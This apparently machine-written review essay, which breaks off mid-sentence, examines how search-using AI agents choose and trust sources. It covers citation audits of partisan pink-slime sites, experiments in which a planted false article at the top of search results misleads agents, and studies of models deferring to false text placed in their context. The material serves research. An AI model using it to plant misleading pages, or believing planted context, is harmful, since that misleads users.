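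In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, described in *Politico Magazine* an audit of how chatbots use "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites made to look like independent local newspapers. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots questions based on the sites' recent coverage. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited a pink slime site. ChatGPT did so most often (70.8%) and Grok least (29.2%). Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so smaller gaps, such as the one between Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%), can be a difference of just two answers.

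NewsGuard built its questions from the sites' own articles, so the 48.2% doesn't measure how often chatbots cite such sites on politics in general. Some of the questions may have been close to data voids, since local newspapers don't cover every candidate for every office. The chatbots cited the left-leaning sites three times as often as the right-leaning ones, and the analysts suggest this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more.

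### A bad choice or a bad menu

Suppose two agents each cite a lifestyle blog in half of their answers about drinking water with meals. The first agent had Mayo Clinic's page in its context every time but didn't use it, while the second never received the page. Counting citations would give both agents the same score, but the first needs to choose sources better, while the second needs a better index or should at least say when it found no good source.

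Citation counts record only which pages an answer cites, so they can't explain why a page is missing. A page can be missing because no crawler copied it, the search tool ranked it too low, the agent didn't open it, or the agent read it and left it out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend that future audits examine the full record of what an engine retrieved, which some products have begun to disclose.

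When there is no record of the sources an AI tool could choose from, ordinary search results can serve as a rough substitute. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, carried out with NewsGuard, in which AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates to search engine links. The AI tools also failed less often than the search engines, though the criteria for failure differed between the two. The similar citation rates would be expected if the tools mostly used what search returned. But the low overlap that Grossman and colleagues found, even between products from the same company, means that a page of Google results is a poor guide to what an AI tool had available.

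Some findings are harder to explain by which sources an agent can reach. The States United Democracy Center (2026), an American nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Every state has such a site, and an agent that doesn't see it in its first results can search for it by name. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to draw on sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though AI Overviews could still use their content. Lack of access can't explain that difference, but publishers that block the crawler may differ from other publishers in ways that do.

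Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up a group of sites posing as local news, while Google's products did not promote them. OpenAI and Google had the same web to draw on, so the difference probably lies in their systems, though it could be in the index, the ranking or the model.

In NewsGuard's audit, only one of the 168 answers noted that a pink slime site it cited was partisan. This result depends much less on what other sources were available, because the chatbots had already found these sites and could have checked who ran them before using them as local news.

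Researchers can choose the pages themselves and give every model the same set, including at least one good page. If a model then repeats a bad page, the reason can't be that it had no better one.

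## Whether a higher position makes an agent believe a page

A page's position can affect an agent's answer in three ways. It can affect which pages the agent opens. For example, an agent may read the top-ranked blog about drinking water with meals and never open the Mayo Clinic page. When several pages are in the context, their order can affect which text the model uses, because language models use some parts of a long input better than others. Finally, an agent that has read every page carefully may still believe the blog because the search tool put it first. Only the third is a case of mistaking rank for authority, but all three can produce the same wrong answer, so an experiment that records only final answers can't tell them apart.

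### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested what happens when a false article ranks first in an agent's search results. They used GPT-5 to write four imitation webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about laws, companies and studies that don't exist, to stop models from answering from what they learned in training. GPT-5 also tried each question four times without searching, and Shah and Ozgur dropped every question it got right at least twice, which left 587.

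Each agent had two tools. One returned ten search results, each with a title, snippet and domain name, and the other opened an article in full. The agent could use them for up to 100 rounds, and its instructions were to be sceptical and compare sources. It got ordinary search results in half the runs, while in the other half a false article written for that question came first in its first list of results.

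One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law, the Agent Accountability Act. At least four articles give the right answer, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites an invented review, and says the "much-cited" lower figure comes from an earlier draft of the law.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
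| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Each model answered every question ten times in each condition, so these drops are not due to chance. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost everything wrong even with ordinary search results.

The agents searched only slightly more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with it and 6.45 without it. The models also stayed confident while their accuracy fell sharply. On the penalty question, GPT-4o opened the false article, stopped searching and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including correct ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

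People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. This was a small check, on 50 questions from one of the four webs, and Shah and Ozgur present it only as evidence that the questions are answerable. It may also flatter the human readers. The same questions came up in both conditions, so someone who had already answered the ordinary version could have remembered the answer. (A score of 93% isn't possible on 50 questions with one answer each, so some questions may have had more than one.)

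### Whether rank caused the drop

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5 believed the false article because it came first. But the runs with ordinary results left the planted article out altogether, so two things changed at once: the agent could now find the article, and the article was at the top. The total drop in accuracy is the sum of two parts:

total drop = (accuracy without the article − accuracy with it in tenth place) + (accuracy with it in tenth place − accuracy with it in first place)

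The second part is the effect of rank. Shah and Ozgur measured only the total drop, which was 46.9 percentage points for GPT-5, because they never tested the article in a lower position. If the article had caused the same drop from tenth place, rank would explain none of it.

The article could well have misled agents from a lower position. It answers the exact question, and Shah and Ozgur designed the questions so that no single true article contains the complete answer. In the penalty example, it also gives a reason to dismiss the correct figure before the agent has read much else. An agent that ignored the order of results might still find this article the most useful of the ten.

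Shah and Ozgur call "positional anchoring", or over-reliance on the top results, a hypothesis, and suggest testing other positions. They did establish that one falsehood in first place is enough to mislead these models. This matters to anyone who can buy or manipulate their way to the top of a results page, whatever the mechanism. The finding is less useful for designing a defence, since shuffling the results would help only if their order was part of the problem.

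Chen and colleagues moved three planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of the list and found that position made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash. They tested only that model, and three pages that agree with each other may mislead a model wherever they appear.

### Swapping a right page and a wrong one

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to isolating rank. They wrote 200 small fictional worlds, each with a question such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always had the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one supporting neither. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the right or the wrong document came first. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

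They also gave each model all the relevant documents at once, without any searching, and again varied which document came first. The table includes five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers when searching (points) | Rise with all text supplied (points) | Wrong answers despite opening a right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 69% |
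| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4% |

The first two columns give the increase when the wrong document came first instead of the right one. The last column covers only searches in which the wrong document came first. While searching, nine of the ten models gave clearly more wrong answers when the wrong document came first. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its result is uncertain.

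Position seems to have affected Claude Opus 5 mostly by changing which documents it opened. When the wrong document came first, Opus opened a right one in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never gave the wrong answer after opening one. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a right document in 193 of 200 runs but still usually gave the wrong answer. Its figures work out to about 68% wrong answers when the wrong document came first and 22% when the right one did.

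Sol's result is probably the best evidence so far that position can affect what a model believes even after it has opened documents on both sides. But it doesn't show that Sol trusted the search tool's ranking, because Sol may have opened the documents in the order listed and favoured whichever it read first.

The near-zero effects with all text supplied are also hard to interpret because, as Xiao and Yu acknowledge, the full-text and search set-ups differ in the evidence available. Each world had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A model with all the text could see this majority, but a searching agent with three tool calls could usually open only one document on each side, so it often faced a tie.

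Choosing the first result in a tie may be reasonable, because rank can be weak evidence of reliability. Here the order was unrelated to accuracy, but the agents had no way to know that. The documents typically had only 17 or 18 words, so the agents had little else to judge them by. An agent could also have reported that the sources disagreed. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its searches, which helps explain why rank affected it so little.

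Getting an agent to open more pages doesn't always help. In a separate test where the user suggested a wrong answer, Xiao and Yu told some agents to look for evidence against their leading answer. MiniMax M2.5 then opened documents that supported the right answer 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The same instruction raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points.

### When the text is already in the context

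Research on position began with the simpler question of whether a model can find a fact in a long input. In 2023, a team led by Nelson Liu introduced the phrase "lost in the middle" for models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of an input and make better use of the beginning and end. A typical test places one relevant passage among irrelevant ones and varies its position. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) puts the original gap in accuracy between the first and middle positions at 15 to 25 percentage points.

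This pattern affects whether a model uses a passage, not whether it believes it. A model that misses Mayo Clinic's page because it is fifth of ten hasn't rated the hospital as less credible than the bloggers. The last passage also does well, so the pattern isn't a preference for high ranks.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, looked for the same pattern in realistic retrieval. They first repeated the artificial test with five passages. A small Qwen model answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last, a much smaller gap than in the original test.

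They then did something earlier studies hadn't, and moved a *distracting* passage, one that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer. To measure how distracting a passage was, they told a model to answer from it or reply that it had no answer:

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model declines to answer

Strongly distracting passages had a larger effect at the beginning or end of the input (36–44%) than in the middle (28–34%), so the positions that help a good passage also help a misleading one.

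Finally, they gave four models the top five passages from an actual search. They tested the search tool's order, the reverse, a random shuffle, and two orders designed around the models' position biases. No other order did significantly better than the shuffle. They suggest this is because good and distracting passages both tend to rank high. With embedding search, over 60% of questions had at least one strongly distracting passage in the top ten. Putting the top results where the model attends most therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others.

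A flat average can therefore hide real effects on individual questions. Someone who plants a page cares about one question, and the page's position might still matter for that question.

Other tests show that the pattern depends on the input and the model:

- *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found the middle penalty mainly in shorter inputs. In longer ones, models did worse when the relevant page came early, which would put a top-ranked page at a disadvantage.
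- *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) found the penalty in systems that retrieve images as well as text.
- In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the political slant of answers from Llama and Gemma models depended more on the documents at the beginning.

Citations give another measure, but a simple count can mislead. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) recorded GPT-5.4 searching the web for 129 everyday questions. The model cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank 5. But search tools put more relevant pages higher, so the model might have preferred the same pages in any order.

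Selvam and Ghosh therefore took the finished searches, swapped the positions of two pages that supported the same fact, and had GPT-5.4 write the answer again. The higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In 56 further pairs, the average effect was exactly zero. Position probably did not cause most of the original 42-point gap.

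Smaller models may be more sensitive to position. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied ChatGPT with the small model GPT-5.4 nano and varied the order of its sources. They found that ChatGPT's preference for the pages its own search ranks highest comes partly from their position. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models two pages at a time over 252,000 trials, and found that relevance and position had the most influence on which page the model cited first. Citing a page first is a weak sign of trust, since a model that discusses two pages in order will cite the first one first.

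### Choosing products

Researchers can easily vary position in shopping experiments, because reordering products doesn't change whether any claim is true. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers and toothpaste, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one product for a typical person.

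They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's score, U, using a standard model of choice:

probability of choosing a product = exp(U) / sum of exp(U) over all eight products

All three models favoured the top row. The estimates imply that if the products were otherwise identical, Claude would choose from the top row 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 59%.

The models' preferences between columns make this look less like respect for rank. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product, the first in reading order, 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Claude would choose it only 11% of the time and the product beside it 27%. Gemini preferred the right-hand half of the page. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row, but the final version reversed this preference. These patterns are hard to explain if the models took position as a sign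 of quality.

Strong position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a ranked list in text, so the way the models read screenshots doesn't fully explain them. Telling the models to ignore position also did little to reduce the effects. A model that deliberately used rank as evidence could presumably stop when told to, so this suggests a habit that the model doesn't control well.

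The models were also less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those labelled "Overall Pick", so they didn't treat every kind of prominence as a recommendation. But an agent reading search results may not see such labels.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, distinguished between opening a listing and choosing it. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents opened more listings than people did. A lower rank still made them less likely to open a listing, but the effect was smaller than in people. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to open listings in the middle.

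Position affected the final choice mostly when the models used little reasoning. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle positions in every model that had one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) similarly found that most models had little position bias when they chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and that people had more.

These results make it slightly less likely that rank alone explains the drop in Synthetic Web, where GPT-5 and o3 lost well over half of their correct answers even though both reason before they answer. But choosing a stapler is quite different from deciding whether a law sets a penalty of $2.5 million or $8.7 million, so the results may not carry over.

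### Why the results differ

The results may differ partly because only some of the studies required the agent to open pages to read them. In Synthetic Web and in Xiao and Yu's searches, the agent saw only titles and snippets until it opened a page, so position could affect which pages it read. Cuconasu and colleagues and Selvam and Ghosh put the text directly into the context, and Chen and colleagues' search tool returned page text with most results. Position had small or inconsistent effects in all three of these studies.

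ACES doesn't fit this explanation, because the models saw every product at once and position still mattered a lot. Position may matter most when a model has no better way to decide. No product in ACES was the right answer, and several may have seemed about equally good. Xiao and Yu's searching agents also often had to weigh one short document against another.

Prior knowledge probably matters too. Shah and Ozgur, like Xiao and Yu, used invented subjects, so the models had nothing to check a claim against. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reviews research finding that prominent search results shift people's attitudes mainly when they don't have strong opinions. If models behave similarly, these experiments overstate the risk for a familiar question like the one about water with meals. Their results may be more accurate for data voids, where the model has as little prior knowledge as it had about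 the Agent Accountability Act.

Finally, models differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another. In Xiao and Yu's test, the effect was almost nine times as large for MiniMax M2.5 as for GLM-5. The null result for Gemini 3 Flash is therefore compatible with a large effect in GPT-5.

### An experiment that would isolate rank

A better test could reuse the questions from Synthetic Web but include the false article in every main run. The researchers would place it first, fifth or tenth and keep the other nine results in the same order. Comparing these runs with some that leave the article out would show how much damage it does at each position. The agents would need full-length articles and a high limit on tool calls so that they could compare sources properly.

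To test whether position affects what agents believe or only which articles they open, half of the agents would choose which of the ten articles to open, and the other half would get the full text of all ten. If position mattered only to the agents that chose, its effect would be on what they read.

Even if the model received the full text of every article, the first article would still differ from the others in both its search rank and its position in the input. The researchers could separate these effects by shuffling the articles and labelling each with a search rank, so that the article marked "rank 1" might appear seventh. If changing the label changed the answer, the model would be treating rank as a reason to believe the article. If only position mattered, the cause would be how the model handles long text.

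Some questions should be ones the model can answer without searching, to test whether knowing the answer makes it less influenced by a page's position. Each case would also need several runs, because GPT-5.4 changed its decision on whether to cite a page 15% of the time when Selvam and Ghosh gave it the same input twice.

If the false article misled the agent as much from tenth place as from first, hiding or shuffling the ranks wouldn't protect the agent. Researchers would then need to find out why it believed the article at all.

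## Why models accept what is placed in their context

An agent that ignores rank can still accept a false page because the page is in its context. Tests on invented subjects like Shah and Ozgur's laws can't measure how strong this tendency is, so a harder test uses facts the model already knows. If a model answers unaided that drinking water with meals doesn't hinder digestion, but gives the opposite answer after reading one blog, the blog's presence has outweighed what the model learned in training.

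To test how much a model defers to its context, researchers create a conflict between the context and the model's parametric knowledge (or "memory"), which is what it learned in training. They ask the model a question with no documents and record its answer. They then write or edit a document to support a different answer, put it in the context and ask again. The more often the model switches to the document's answer, the more it defers to its context.

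### Two early experiments

Whether a model accepts a false document depends heavily on how researchers write it. At first, they only replaced one name with another. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. Models mostly kept their own answers when they read passages like this, so they seemed stubborn.

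Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a new, coherent passage for the wrong answer instead. They tested eight models, which could choose the answer from memory, the passage's answer or "uncertain", and calculated:

memorisation ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + passage answers)

On one set of questions, GPT-4's ratio was 8.9% when all the evidence contradicted its memory, 65.4% when one passage supported its memory and one contradicted it, and 50.3% when one supported it and two contradicted it. The last case resembles the water search, in which Mayo Clinic's page probably agrees with what the model learned and two blogs don't.

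Switching wasn't always a mistake, because GPT-4 had answered only about half of these questions correctly from memory. The prompt also told the models to answer from the evidence, so the ratio was low partly because they followed instructions.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models replace their own answer with one from a document, both when the document is right and when it is wrong. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, recent news and Olympic records, and changed the answer in each source document by various amounts. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both models adopted the document's answer in about 90% of cases.

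The models were less likely to accept larger errors. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, although the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. The models also deferred less when they were more confident. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it preferred the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often.

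### Newer models

Stronger models still defer to false documents in their context. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath et al., November 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on facts that all five reliably knew. When a document contradicted those facts, most answers to multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health followed the document. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew.

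Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Plausible errors are also the ones users are least likely to notice without help. The models rated plausibility themselves, so experts might have ranked the documents differently.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), an independent researcher, found much higher rates of deference in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Each of 450 questions came after a single contradicting sentence, with no other instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

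These figures probably overstate misplaced trust. Without the sentence, the three models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the sentence often did not replace a correct answer. A program picked the wrong answers at random, and some were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model that accepts almost every such sentence may be treating it as a premise the user wants it to adopt, not as evidence.

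It isn't clear how much reasoning before answering helps. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones in most kinds of conflict, though all of them lost a lot of accuracy. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong name. The reasoning version of the model was more likely to decline to answer when it had little knowledge of the surrounding facts.

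A model can also identify a conflict in its reasoning without reporting it in its answer. In Luo and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Many products hide the reasoning, so users don't see conflicts that are mentioned only there.

### Where the deference comes from

Developers can train models to defer to the text they are given. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made answers more faithful to the supplied text on 11 kinds of task by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. According to *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), such training mostly rewards answers that are correct given the context. Those answers can be false if the context is wrong. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) goes further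 and trains a model on documents that contradict what it has memorised, so that it relies on retrieved text instead.

These methods show that training can produce deference, but not how much of the deference in commercial models comes from training. Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites earlier work in which training a model on questions it could already answer made it rely more on memory.

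Benchmarks may encourage this kind of training. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) point out in *Task Matters* that most earlier studies of conflict assumed the model should follow the supplied passage. The FaithEval benchmark, for example, tests whether a model stays faithful to its context even if, in the words of its title, "The Moon is Made of Marshmallows", so a model that repeats the false claim passes. Luo and colleagues reused FaithEval's items but treated the model's own knowledge as correct, so the same answer would count as wrong. Developers who want high scores on tests like FaithEval have a reason to make their models more deferential to context, though this is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect.

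The evidence that prompts are a cause is stronger, because researchers can change the prompt and keep everything else the same. Jeripity Venkata did this with 100 questions. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%. The open models changed less, with Llama 4 Maverick still following it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

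Developers may be telling models to defer to retrieved text without meaning to. Wu and colleagues based their standard prompt on templates from two popular software libraries. It reads "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question" and doesn't mention that the context could be wrong. GPT-4 deferred less when the researchers invited it to use its judgement.

But prompts can't be the whole explanation, since Jeripity Venkata's models deferred almost every time without any instruction. A better prompt doesn't always prevent deference either. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on its own knowledge, and it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and 33.7% when a plausible one did. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question can have several acceptable answers, so GPT-5.2 may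 often have switched to another defensible answer.

The format of the input may matter too, since nothing in a search tool's usual output marks a page as vetted. There is only indirect evidence that this makes models defer to the page. When Jeripity Venkata reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence, the model still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. When the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation, the rate fell to 84.0%. This suggests that models respond to where text sits in the input, but in the second version the user's message also began with a statement that a new source disagreed, which could have caused the drop.

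Finally, any document in the context may change how a model approaches a question. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) notes that a model with retrieved text bases its answer on both the text and the question, so the text can override the answer the model would otherwise have given. Even irrelevant text can have an effect. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage, it repeated the answer it had earlier given from memory in only 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72%. It seems to have tried to answer from the passage instead of from what it already knew.

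### The case for deference

Deferring to documents is often sensible, because developers add search to fill gaps in a model's memory and update outdated information. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with the correct article. Across all subjects, the correct document raised its accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1%.

Models that trust their memories too much also make mistakes. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Gemini 3, while disconnected from the internet, would not accept that it was 2025 and accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could get live information.

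In a more serious case, ChatGPT was asked about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened in January 2026. It answered "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* adds that ChatGPT attributed the confusion to things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Claude and Google's assistant got the news right.

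Neither case clearly involves a model rejecting a page it had retrieved. But an agent that trusted its memory more could use the same reasoning to dismiss a true news report. This problem may be worst for facts that change over time, where updates matter most. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least persuasive on such facts and on disputed ones.

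### Why a fixed level of deference can't work

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions, reading one document for each. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | 500 | 60 |
| **Memory wrong** | 340 | 100 |

The agent gets the first 500 right whatever it does, and the last 100 wrong unless it declines to answer. Its level of deference matters only in the other two cells. If it follows the document in a share d of these disagreements, then:

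errors = 60 × d + 340 × (1 − d) + 100

An agent that always follows the document makes 160 errors, and one that always relies on its memory makes 440. At d = 0.8 the agent makes 216 errors, because it rejects 12 of the 60 false documents but also 68 of the 340 useful corrections.

Full deference is therefore the best fixed policy here, even though it means the agent accepts every false document that contradicts a correct memory. On a subject where sellers have planted many pages, the counts of 60 and 340 might be reversed, and the agent would do best to ignore the documents. Because errors rise or fall in a straight line as d changes, no fixed level in between can beat the better extreme. To do better, an agent has to defer more on some questions than on others.

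Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without the document, then used its confidence in each answer to choose between them. Models tend to be more confident when they have a document, so the researchers ranked each score against others from the same condition and chose the answer with the higher rank. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. When they instead chose the answer from memory at random, at a rate that rejected correct documents as often as the confidence method did, accuracy was 57.5%.

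Choosing case by case reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it. Half of the test cases had a correct memory and a wrong document, and half had the reverse. When the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted its answer about 21% of the time, down from about 61%. When the memory was wrong, GPT-4o stuck to it 17% of the time, up from about 4%. At these rates, the method reduces total errors only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of such disagreements, so an agent that reads mostly accurate pages could make more errors with it.

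### When models reject a page

Models reject some of what they read, most often when a claim is plainly false or contradicts something they know well. In Jeripity Venkata's test with the earlier answer as a separate turn, Claude followed the false sentence on 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most popular. Knowing related facts also helps. In a test by Xu and colleagues, one misleading input lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17.6 points on questions where it knew many of the surrounding facts and by 28.8 points where it knew few, although it had answered both groups perfectly beforehand.

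Reading more pages can also help. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o's rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 58% to 38%, so experiments with a single document may overstate the risk for an agent that reads several pages. But the extra documents also made the models, especially Claude Opus, less likely to adopt a correct answer.

None of this helps much in a data void, where a planted page needs only to be plausible.

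Models seem to be much more selective when they recommend products. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) analysed about 37,000 runs, mainly of GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 215 shopping and business questions and a list of 533 brands. When a brand came up, the models recommended it only 13% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and how well known the brand was. For category leaders such as Salesforce, the range was 25% to 41%. All four authors work at Unusual, a company that researches how AI systems recommend brands, and the paper gives marketing advice based on the finding that visibility alone isn't enough.

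The audit shows that models often don't recommend brands that come up in a search. But a low rate is partly unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few recommendations. On a subset of 50 questions, GPT-5.4 mini named 7.7 brands per answer and recommended 3.3. The count of recommendations is also conservative, because two AI judges had to agree that the answer recommended the brand. A brand could also count as having come up if the model named it from memory, without any page mentioning it.

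An agent could accept every claim it read about ten payroll programs and still recommend only three, so leaving out a brand doesn't show that it disbelieved the page. Jack and colleagues list other possible reasons for an omission, such as a poor match with the buyer, and their data can't separate them. The audit didn't test what the models do with false claims.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) shows how strongly memory can affect such choices. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash each chose from ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. They picked the real brand in all 670 trials. The models chose the name they recognised, even though the invented brands were also in the context and the models had found nothing wrong with them.

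## How models weigh who is speaking

A preference for familiar names could help an agent that recognises Mayo Clinic but not the two bloggers. The preference helps only if the agent uses its information about a source when choosing which claims to accept, and if the names it favours belong to reliable sources.

### When the sources have no names

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, contentious questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers used Google to collect passages on both sides, showed the model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, and asked for a yes or no answer. They showed each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

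In every model except GPT-4, passages closer in meaning to the question won much more often. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. When Wan and colleagues edited the passages, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or lowered the win rate, but adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially. A blogger could get a similar effect by using the question as a title.

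Wan and colleagues note that people, unlike the models, tend to find references convincing. Ignoring references isn't clearly a fault, though, since anyone can add them to a page. The models also had little else to judge a source by, because the researchers left out the web address, publisher and date. The experiment therefore shows what sways a model when it isn't told who published a page.

### Invented facts from invented sources

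Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested source names directly. They gave 13 open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) two tables about the same fictional person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. The source was a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose one of the two details, and the researchers calculated:

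source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without sources

If a model has a 50% chance of choosing answer A when neither table has a source, and a 65% chance when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference the model had for the answer itself. Schuster and colleagues used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders.

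All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had little effect.

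This order seems a reasonable default, since a civil registry ought to know when someone was born. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that it is right everywhere, and they point out that private interests can capture institutions. The order hardly changed when the models could reply that the question had no answer. Most of them rarely gave that reply, even though the tables didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

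### The same table twice

The ranking was fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim that they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference (points) | Which source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.04 | Social media |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.90 | Social media |
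| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 | Government |

Two people who agree can be better evidence than one, but repeating one person's claim adds no evidence. Yet showing the models a second copy of the table moved them by about 30 points, and crediting that copy to a different user added only about 4 more. An agent whose search returns the same blog post from two addresses could likewise give the post too much weight.

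Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, using its own untrained version as the teacher. Training minimised:

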